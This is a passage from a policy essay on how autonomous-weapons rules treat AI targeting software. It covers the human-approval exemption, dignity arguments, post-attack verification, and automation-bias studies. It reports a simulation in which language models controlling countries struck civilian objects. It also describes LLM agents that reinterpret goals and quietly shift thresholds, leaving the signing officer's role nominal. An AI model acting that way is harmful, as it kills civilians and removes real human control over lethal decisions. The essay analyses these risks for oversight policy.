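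Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This would settle the case of the forty drones. It would affect the exemption much less, because the words "without further intervention" still exclude a program that gives its list to an officer. They also write that the new scope would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far broader than their definition and could include the program that ranked the valley's buildings.

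Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue that decision-support systems are not weapons. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), they separate the use of a weapon from two earlier stages, the decision to start an operation and the targeting process. Decision-support systems help with targeting. Humans then decide whether to proceed and pass targets to the people who operate the weapons.

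That fairly describes an officer who reviews warehouse 14 and sends it to an air crew, but not software that sends targets straight to drones. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem, since Bondar and Mande are mostly worried about software with no human between it and the weapon. By their account, Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and does not coordinate thousands of drones in real time.

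### Agents that draft the strike order

Suppose the officer instead types, "Find out where tonight's rockets are coming from and propose a response." A group of AI agents divides the request into tasks and sends a drone to look again at warehouse 14. The agents give an intercepted phone call more weight than a blurred image, recall that similar traffic came before an earlier attack, and draft a strike order. The officer reads and signs it.

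Under both definitions the officer has selected the warehouse, and the agents are decision support. Davidovic thinks the officer's role in such a case is largely nominal. She identifies four features of agents built on large language models that make them useful for this work and also displace human judgment:

- **Initiative:** the agent decides what to investigate next and when to consult a person.
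- **Interpretation:** it works out what ambiguous reports, and its own instructions, mean.
- **Goal-directedness:** it turns a commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change.
- **Dynamic memory:** it uses past observations and decisions to judge new evidence.

In older software, people usually set the goals and alert thresholds in advance, by writing them down or through training. An agent can change the threshold as it works. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent remembers that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it proceeds with lower confidence or sends another sensor. Even if programmers write an explicit rule about when to ask a human, a language model may have to interpret it.

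Her standard requires human judgment to help explain and justify the outcome. Signing the order does not meet it, even if the strike could not have happened without the signature. She compares the officer to a prosecutor whose police file places a suspect near a murder with the right type of gun but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. If the prosecutor charges the suspect, that omission is the main explanation for the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

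The comparison shows how an honest and careful person can approve a bad decision. It does not show that agents are worse than human analysts, because the police in the example are human and intelligence staff have always filtered what commanders see. Davidovic's case against agents has to rest on the other features, such as thresholds that shift during the work and reasoning that people cannot easily reconstruct. The example also suggests a partial remedy. A prosecutor who could search the full file might find the video, and an officer who could see the evidence the agents discounted would be in a stronger position than one who saw only the draft.

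Davidovic doubts that people monitoring an agent in real time could follow its many small decisions without using another agent to interpret them, and she leaves open whether that kind of oversight would be enough. She also rejects the idea that human judgment during development and testing is sufficient, because the agent may have reworked the goals of both the developer and the commander by the time of the strike.

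In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. If the agents work as Davidovic describes, the definitions miss the most danger in this case, because everything except the human sign-off falls under the lighter rules.

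### An old gun under a strict definition

The Phalanx gun shows the opposite problem. When too many missiles are approaching a ship, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and fires at them automatically. Horowitz told Schneider that the US military and about 40 others have had automated weapons of this sort since the early 1980s. These weapons mostly use predictable, hand-written rules. In automatic mode, the Phalanx selects and engages targets itself, so it is an autonomous weapon, but its job is narrow. It shoots at fast objects coming towards a ship, often over open sea, because a person would be too slow to do so.

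The UN draft appears to cover the gun, because the expert group's earlier text specified that a system used only to destroy objects was not excluded. The US directive also covers it but normally exempts it from senior review. A similar land-based gun, used against rockets and mortar shells, could count as semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*.

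Excusing the old guns makes sense, but the exception has grown. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 version excused a supervised weapon only if it was in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition and also excuses supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they target only equipment. For those weapons, it does not require the incoming attack to be urgent or overwhelming. One analyst told Breaking Defense that the change had made it easier to develop a robot dog armed with a gun. The directive's exceptions can therefore excuse new weapons whose risks are less familiar than those of the Phalanx.

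### How much the hard cases prove

Every legal line has borderline cases, but it can still be sensible. A driving age of eighteen, for example, keeps some careful seventeen-year-olds off the road and allows some reckless adults to drive. Most military systems are also easy to classify, such as a program that schedules truck repairs, which is not an autonomous weapon, or a drone that hunts for radars by itself, which is. Officials need a definition they can apply to hundreds of projects, and a vaguer test based on overall danger might cause more disputes than it settled.

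People with quite different aims defend the existing categories for roughly these reasons. The ICRC (2026), which wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, calls the UN definition workable and warns states not to narrow it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the American terms. Horowitz and Kahn think autonomy is a spectrum, so the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, but they do not think decision support belongs on that spectrum.

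This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is blurry. Of the seven cases, only the software that commands many drones lacks a clear classification under the US text, and better drafting could fix that. It is a weaker answer to the cases of the fifty targets and the AI agents, where the systems are fairly easy to classify and the problem is that they are exempt. The definitions depend on whether a person chose the target, regardless of what that person knew, and more precise wording would not change that.

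### The incentive to add a button

A line based on human choice also gives designers a reason to add a step in which a person chooses. Suppose a company builds a drone that finds and attacks rocket trucks by itself, which means it needs senior approval in the United States. Its engineers replace the automatic mode with a screen that shows the operator a small image of each truck with an "approve" button. The operator now selects every target, so the drone is semi-autonomous and no longer needs senior approval.

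Adding an approval button does not change the drone's sensors, training data or error rate. The button makes the drone safer only if the operator can recognise a milk tanker in the image and has time to refuse. Otherwise, it is a nominal approval step, which satisfies the wording of the rule even though the operator lacks the time, information or authority to make a real choice.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, so adding the button mostly avoids delay and scrutiny. An article in Lawfare reports a widespread belief, even inside the defence department, that it bans some types. Officials who believe this have an even stronger reason to avoid the autonomous label. The rules therefore give companies an incentive to add a button, but this does not prove that any company has done so to escape review.

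The directive offers some protection against relabelling. Scharre notes that the 2023 version requires review of a weapon with an autonomous mode, so the company could not avoid review by keeping the old mode behind a switch, unless another exception applied. The directive also requires the operator to retain control over the choice of target, so the officials who record why a weapon needs no review could reject a button that gives the operator no real control. But it gives them no test for recognising such a button, and these protections do not apply to separate software that only supplies a list.

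AI companies that rely on contract terms face the same difficulty. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, programs that screen how customers use its models, could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. A supplier might see a request for a target list without learning whether an officer studied the result for an hour or approved it at once.

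A real choice is easier to distinguish from a nominal one before a system enters service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than failures by operators. Testers could mix some milk tankers in with the rocket trucks and count how many tankers the operators reject as targets. By adding the button, the company avoids the US senior review, which would have checked whether the controls allow appropriate human judgment.

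## The case for treating the human trigger as the key safeguard

An approval button can become a formality, but that alone does not refute the exemption. Its defenders can answer that a person at the final step gives protection no earlier check can give, and that stricter rules on everything else would cost more than they save. Few people hold every part of this view. At full strength, it runs as follows:

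1. Firing is the step nobody can undo, so it is the last chance to stop an error, wherever the error began. Commanders put great weight on this step. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said that AI tools sped up his staff's work but that humans would always "make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot", Arab News reports.
2. A human at that step can catch errors. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, writes as a former US Army Ranger platoon leader that AI should inform the decision to kill but not make it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks only a person can judge which.
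3. A human at that step keeps someone answerable. Governments agree that legal responsibility rests with people and cannot pass to a machine, according to Blanchard and Bruun.
4. A machine's decision to kill someone is a distinct moral wrong, even if the target is lawful. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the late Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, both argued this, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against "digital dehumanization".
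5. Decision support can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said AI could improve the quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions, as Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, records. The software company Palantir advertises its Titan targeting truck in similar terms.
6. Strict rules on all such software would burden harmless uses and slow adoption while rivals press ahead. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that demands for close human control already hold back military advantage.
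7. A simple line is easier to agree on and to check. The physicist Jürgen Altmann proposes a treaty rule that a responsible human must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains how inspectors could enforce it.

If all this is right, the exemption is justified.

Ramos supports the human trigger with a story about his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The story is better evidence that people will take responsibility for errors than that they will catch them. Both claims need more evidence, the first from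 the law of responsibility and the second from experiments on human checking.

### The last chance to stop an error

People who want a human in charge often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, and he refused to report a confirmed attack. Sunlight on clouds had set off a false alarm.

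But Petrov's job was to judge a warning and pass it up to the people who might order a launch, not to pull the trigger himself. He said thirty years later that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to Arab News. If he was right, the human check that mattered came several steps before the final decision, and the people making that decision would have trusted the report they received.

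The same could happen with warehouse 14. The pilot has the last chance to stop the strike but probably the least time and information to judge whether the building is a depot.

Still, only someone at the last step can respond to what has just changed. If a bus stops beside the warehouse after the officer approves the strike, the people who reviewed the target list could not have known. This is a strong reason to keep a person at the last step, but it does not justify relaxing the earlier checks.

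### Does a human signature satisfy the dignity argument?

The dignity argument is unusual because better technology would not answer it. Engineers might one day make autonomous weapons as accurate as people, but a machine would still be deciding who dies. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the argument to campaigners for this reason. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) explains one version, which draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. In another version, which Lawfare quotes, Heyns wrote that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot grasp what it means to kill someone.

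Suppose a program gives the officer fifty names instead of fifty buildings. It has scored each man by his phone calls, his contacts and how often he moves house. The officer approves the list in ten minutes. A human has made the final decision, but whether that removes the wrong depends on what was wrong in the first place.

If the wrong is that a machine releases the weapon, the officer's approval removes that wrong entirely, even if the officer has not read the list. Few people who care about dignity would accept this. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes Asaro's objection to an automated system "making the decision to take a human life", which concerns the decision more than the release. If the wrong is that nobody considered the victim as a person, an officer hardly corrects it by looking at a name and a score for twelve seconds.

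Wood and colleagues suggest that decision support may be worse than autonomous weapons in one respect, because software that nominates targets is more likely to let people offload the task of deciding who might live or die. One plausible reason is that a commander who sends out a drone to hunt for rocket trucks knows that no one else will make the decision, while an officer given a finished list of targets may feel that someone already has.

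A defender of the human trigger can reply that the officer can still say no. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a review whose Polish title means roughly "without a right to mercy", examines four dignity arguments against autonomous weapons. It finds only one both valid and distinct from other objections, namely that a machine cannot show mercy. An officer who sees that one of the fifty men is carrying his daughter can spare him, even where the law would permit the strike. Replacing the officer's approval button with an autonomous drone would remove that possibility. But the officer can show this mercy only if he sees the man, not just his score. The review also concludes that the lack of mercy is not enough to justify a global ban.

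Other critics doubt that appeals to dignity can settle the debate. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* finds it unclear whether autonomous weapons violate dignity more seriously than other weapons do. A precise weapon that kills instantly might even be an improvement. Artillery crews firing at map coordinates may already know nothing about the people they kill.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders often won't be able to tell whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who is never caught. But he thinks such wrongs are an awkward basis for regulating war, where the rules mostly aim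 to reduce physical harm.

Public opinion fits the exemption fairly well. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of that use, but the objection made much less difference to their views of the other five.

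A government that regulates only the trigger could therefore expect little public resistance. But the public may still be wrong about the ethics. Jungherr and colleagues point out that most people have little direct experience of military decisions and rely on general attitudes to AI and the use of force.

The dignity argument still applies when a person merely approves a machine's choice, but in that case it is an argument against the exemption. Anyone who thinks a human must make the decision to kill has reason to care how the fifty names reached the officer and how much the officer knew about each man before approving.

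### Whether the software spares civilians

Some ideas for using AI to protect civilians are sensible. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes software that would watch the area around a target and alert the crew if someone walked into it, since crews can fixate on the target and miss passers-by. Another program would compare the latest images with those used for the damage estimate and flag any change, such as a new tent. Blanchard and Bruun mention a proposal to improve damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure, so that planners would know if a water main ran beneath a target.

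Support for these ideas extends beyond the armed forces. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record but says humans should remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

However, these are proposals and hopes, not measurements of lives saved. The ICRC's *Algorithms of War* (2023) notes that new military technology often comes with claims that it will reduce civilian harm. To test such a claim, researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without the software and count the dead reliably in both groups. Armed forces rarely publish the records needed for this comparison.

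Drinkall had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, control countries' actions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three breached the principle of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on, with the average simulated casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

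These results are weak evidence of how today's military software performs. Much stronger models have since replaced the three that Drinkall tested, and he used them without any military adaptation. The models also chose actions themselves, with no officer to reject a bad suggestion. The nearly fourfold gap between two models in the same test is more informative. It suggests that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much risk to civilians to accept, and it will not know how much unless somebody tests the model first.

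Even software that makes each strike more accurate can increase the total harm. Suppose a coalition attacks ten buildings a week and kills one civilian for every two attacks, or five a week. New software halves the rate to one for every four attacks, but it finds targets so quickly that the coalition now attacks thirty buildings a week. Civilian deaths rise to seven or eight a week. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that decision support expands the scale and speed at which armed forces can generate lawful targets. In the debate about Gaza, the Israeli army argues that its systems improve precision, while the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contends that faster targeting also meant faster civilian deaths.

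A defender could answer that the extra strikes might shorten the war, or that the coalition would have carried them out anyway with worse information. Either could be true in a particular war, but it would need evidence.

The accuracy claim is a reason to use software only if the software is good, so it is an odd reason to exempt the software from strict testing. The better argument for leniency is that slow reviews delay tools that save lives. A state could deal with this by treating tools differently according to what happens when they fail. A false alarm from a program that looks for passers-by delays a strike, while a false identification from a program that nominates targets may lead the crew to bomb a grain store. The program that looks for passers-by still needs testing, because a crew may stop looking for civilians once it expects the software to find them, but a state would have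 good reason to review it faster.

### Rivals, speed and truck repairs

The competitive argument is that an army that spends months reviewing its own software may lose to an enemy that uses AI to find and strike targets in minutes. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks calls this logic incomplete but "not necessarily wrong". It accepts that Western armed forces need to match their rivals' capabilities and cannot do so with their current methods of oversight. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the US campaign against Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision if they are made one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have over fourteen minutes, if the force had enough qualified people.

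The essay recommends redesigning oversight and using AI for part of it. One program could propose a target while another challenged the proposal on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second might flag that the target sits beside a cultural site, or that the commander who lives there is secretly discussing a ceasefire. British doctrine already has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a separate policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. The essay argues that this kind of restraint holds alliances together and keeps the public's consent, which makes careful oversight a strategic advantage.

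This is attractive, but it may not persuade a commander who expects a missile attack tomorrow, because the benefits of legitimacy come slowly. A program that checks another program may also share its blind spots, especially if both learned from similar data.

A more basic problem with the competitive argument is that it also counts against the human trigger. If seconds decide battles, the person who has to approve each strike is the slowest part of the process. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this. They regard "meaningful human control" as a form of micromanagement and would replace it with command. A commander would set the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and machines would have some freedom in carrying out the order, as trusted subordinates do. A government that exempts decision support to keep up with its rivals therefore needs to explain why the same argument does not also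 justify removing human approval.

The other half of the argument is that a rule covering all military AI would burden harmless uses. It would impose the same paperwork on a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes as on one that lists people to attack. Wood and colleagues object to regulating "AI" as a single thing for a similar reason, and they put maintenance and target nomination in separate classes with different risks. Blanchard and Bruun also distinguish targeting, which they treat as a high-risk use, from supply chains, maintenance and conflict forecasting.

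The difficult systems lie between those extremes. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues class it as intelligence processing, but note that it could contribute heavily to strikes and that an intelligence program can make the same mistake as a target-nominating program. Experts also disagree about where particular products belong. Wood and colleagues treat Palantir's Titan as a targeting system, while Drinkall gives it as an example of software that helps commanders observe and understand a battlefield rather than software that proposes what to do.

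A rule could avoid much of this trouble by applying to the use instead of the product. Strict requirements would apply once anyone put a program's output into the file used to justify a target. They would never apply to the truck-repair program. A program that studies satellite images of roads to plan supply convoys would stay under light rules until an analyst used it to look for rocket trucks. The armed forces would have to record where the information in each target file came from, which would take time, but investigators need the same record after a mistaken strike. The worry about harmless uses is therefore a strong argument against a strict rule for all military software, but a weak one against a strict rule for targeting software.

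### Proving that a person decided

The rule "A human must decide on every attack" is shorter than any rule about data quality, interface design and review times. Governments have also found it easier to discuss. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, while Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating decision-support systems.

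The rule is much harder to check than to state. Inspectors can count missiles and look for uranium enrichment equipment, but a remote-controlled drone may differ from an autonomous one by a single software setting (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. Armed forces would refuse to show inspectors their code, and even if they agreed, they could load a different version the next day.

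Altmann's solution is to check after the attack. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed the idea in 2013, and it also appears in ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control. It works in five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
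2. A computer turns each record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The control station sends its hash to the weapon with the time attached. The hash stored on board shows that the two were in contact when the weapon attacked.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during periodic inspections or over a secure link. The state keeps the records, so its enemies learn nothing useful.
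5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, at random or because of a suspicion, and asks for the full records. If the state has altered them, the hashes will no longer match.

The extra cost would be small, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political will. He also says researchers still need to study how states might cheat. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the computer sealed it, but not that the record was genuine when it was sealed.

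Kallenborn suggests looking for outside clues as well. If a drone reacts faster than any person could, or hundreds of drones adapt together to events, a human probably did not choose each target. A crashed drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. But a military drone may destroy itself or encrypt its data, and drones flying a pre-programmed route can look like a coordinated swarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that participating countries monitor the computing power used for military AI, if research shows that limiting it would reduce the risks. Such monitoring might reveal a large development programme, but not who decided on a particular strike.

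With enough cooperation, an outsider might be able to verify that a person gave the command, but not necessarily that the person made a real choice. Altmann's records would help a little, since they might show that the operator looked at an image for four seconds before firing. But they would start just before the operator selected the target, so they would not show how a program had ranked four hundred buildings or what evidence it had left out. His rule also covers only uncrewed weapons, so it would not apply to the strike on warehouse 14 if a pilot dropped the bomb.

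The same technique could work at headquarters, where software could seal a record of each nomination, the evidence the officer opened and the time that passed before approval. This would be more intrusive than a record of the final command, and states would probably resist it more. But it suggests that the human trigger is not uniquely easy to check, and is easy to check only if inspectors do not ask what the human knew.

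### When a human trigger makes things worse

In some situations, requiring a person to fire the weapon is more dangerous than letting it fire automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds. If a sailor has to study a screen and press "approve", the missile may hit before the sailor decides. A sailor who has learned to approve everything immediately adds little protection for a friendly aircraft that strays into range. An automatic gun that engineers have tested thousands of times against realistic targets might protect both the ship and the aircraft better.

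Many people who want humans to control weapons accept some exceptions. ICRAC sets apart certain strictly defensive systems that protect people when human reactions are too slow. Altmann would exempt close-in guns such as the Phalanx. Ramos accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor, but not in a street full of rubble, civilians and hidden fighters.

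If machines are better than sailors at defending ships, as these concessions allow, they may one day be better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians in a city. Ramos replies that more data and computing power will not close the gap, because the soldier's task calls for judgment. That is a prediction about technology, and some similar predictions about AI have turned out to be wrong. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) do not rely on such a prediction, because they argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of combat better than humans do. Their view could hold whatever the test results, but it also means accepting some deaths that a better machine would have prevented.

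Nobody has to settle that dispute for the narrow defensive cases. Shooting down incoming missiles involves no decision to kill a person, although firing at crewed aircraft does. A gun that fires only at missiles can be acceptable without a human trigger because its job is narrow and it has a long record of testing. The program that ranks buildings in a farming valley has a much broader job in much more confusing surroundings, but under the exemption it can enter service with less testing than the gun because an officer will press the button.

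## Whether human approval catches the machine's errors

Whether it is safe to rely on an officer to check the targets a program nominates depends on how many of the bad ones the officer stops. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people catch a machine's errors, though mostly outside the armed forces.

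### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an *error of commission* when they act on a wrong output, for instance by bombing a grain store that a program has labelled a depot. They make an *error of omission* when they fail to act because the program flagged nothing, for instance by not examining the real depot, which the program ranked 211th. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's output despite good reason to believe it.

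Trusting a machine too much or too little can cause deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in which three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgment.

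Making the machine more reliable can make people check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be checking a program least carefully when it makes a mistake after a long run of good nominations.

### Civilians in simulated attacks

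Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers in charge of a simulated drone. In each of twelve rounds, a volunteer saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed half the time, whether or not the volunteer was right.

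When the robot disagreed with them, 135 students reversed their identifications in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent on their first answers to 54 percent. 423 American adults recruited online reversed theirs in 67 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People were somewhat less willing to change a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one.

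The volunteers had almost nothing to check the robot against, because they could no longer see the marked photographs and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so they had some reason to defer to it. Still, the robot had told them it could be wrong, and it kept disagreeing with them, which might have made them more suspicious. The experiment shows how people behave when they are unsure and cannot look again, but Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification.

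In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell pictures of friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, they saw a suggestion described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more understand its limits. These percentages include rounds in which the AI gave good advice or agreed with the person, so they are not error rates and cannot be compared directly with Holbrook's.

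### Cadets, sonar operators and radiologists

More recent studies have tested people with military training. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for other differences.

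The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Members of both groups rejected a correct AI suggestion in about 45 percent of the rounds analysed. Because the rounds analysed included some with wrong advice, the rejection rate for correct advice alone must have been higher. Some of the cadets' resistance to bad advice may have been reluctance to change their minds.

The experiment also made checking easier than it often is in practice, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An officer who opens a list of nominated targets, by contrast, sees the machine's answer first.

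Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, came closer to real military work by studying 36 active-duty US personnel whose jobs include searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. A program circled suspicious objects, and the operators accepted or rejected each suggestion. They accepted 21 to 27 percent of the false suggestions and rejected 17 to 22 percent of the correct ones. Rested operators found about 79 percent of the main targets with or without the program's help.

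The operators stayed awake for more than 24 hours and repeated the task through the night. Their detection rate did not fall, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. If a headquarters relies on officers to say which targets they are unsure about, a tired officer may ask for a second opinion on the wrong ones.

Radiologists did much worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Expertise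 protected the radiologists only partly, even though they could see the image themselves. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also found automation bias among physicians advised by a large language model.

In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher describes an experiment, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, that found no automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. But distrusting a machine is not the same as being able to identify its errors. A reviewer who rejects half its nominations at random will stop about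 half its mistakes, but will also reject about half the good targets.

Machine advice may also be no more persuasive than a colleague's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. About 48 percent changed their answer after hearing the recommendation, whether it came from a robot or a human. Almost all of them changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. There was no correct answer, so the study measured the advisers' influence rather than the cadets' ability to catch errors.

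The results range from a group that resisted more than nine in ten pieces of bad advice to one that gave the right answer in only a fifth of the cases where the advice was bad. How well human approval catches errors therefore depends heavily on who is reviewing, what they can see and when they see it.

### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments with civilians are good at isolating causes because researchers can show thousands of people the same picture and change only the source of the advice. If people in nine countries rely on advice when a task is hard, it would be surprising if soldiers did not.

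An armed force cannot learn from these experiments how many errors its own officers will catch. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, but the civilians they were compared with got only 52 percent. The task had two possible answers, so many of the civilians were close to guessing. A trained targeting team knows its job much better, can ask for another drone pass, and may have a lawyer in the room.

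Real crews also face pressures that volunteers do not. They may use the same software every day for months, with little sleep and a commander waiting for an answer. The cadets spent a median of twelve minutes on a survey for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and later-career officers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) aims for realism in another way, with a detailed replica of a military targeting system.

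A trained crew could do better or worse than the volunteers, so a government that relies on the officer as its main safeguard needs evidence from its own officers, using its own software at the speed it expects in war.

### What a useful check needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence. Seven seconds may be enough to compare the outline of a wing with a chart, but finding out what people keep in a warehouse takes longer, especially if the answer depends on reports from several nights.

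The reviewing officer also needs information that did not come through the program. It could come from a recent photograph taken from another angle, a register of grain stores, or a call to someone who knows the valley. Without it, the officer can check only whether the program's conclusion fits the program's own evidence.

Training has to cover both the task and the machine's typical errors. An officer should know what a depot looks like and that the program tends to confuse depots with farms at harvest time. An officer who knows only that "AI can make mistakes" won't know which mistakes to look for.

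Officers must also have the authority to refuse a nomination, and must not suffer for using it. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, the climate set by commanders and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or as "friction to be minimized". If a headquarters praises the team that clears the most targets, an officer who sends ten back for more checks will look slow. None of the aircraft, sonar or drone experiments penalized refusal in this way, so they may overstate how often a real reviewer would object.

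Even an officer with all these advantages can check only what appears on the screen. The War on the Rocks article distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives and discounts them, from a process that removes options before the commander knows there was a choice. Ranking can also steer attention among the options that remain. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on the prints that the shuffled list seemed to favour.

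### A thousand nominations

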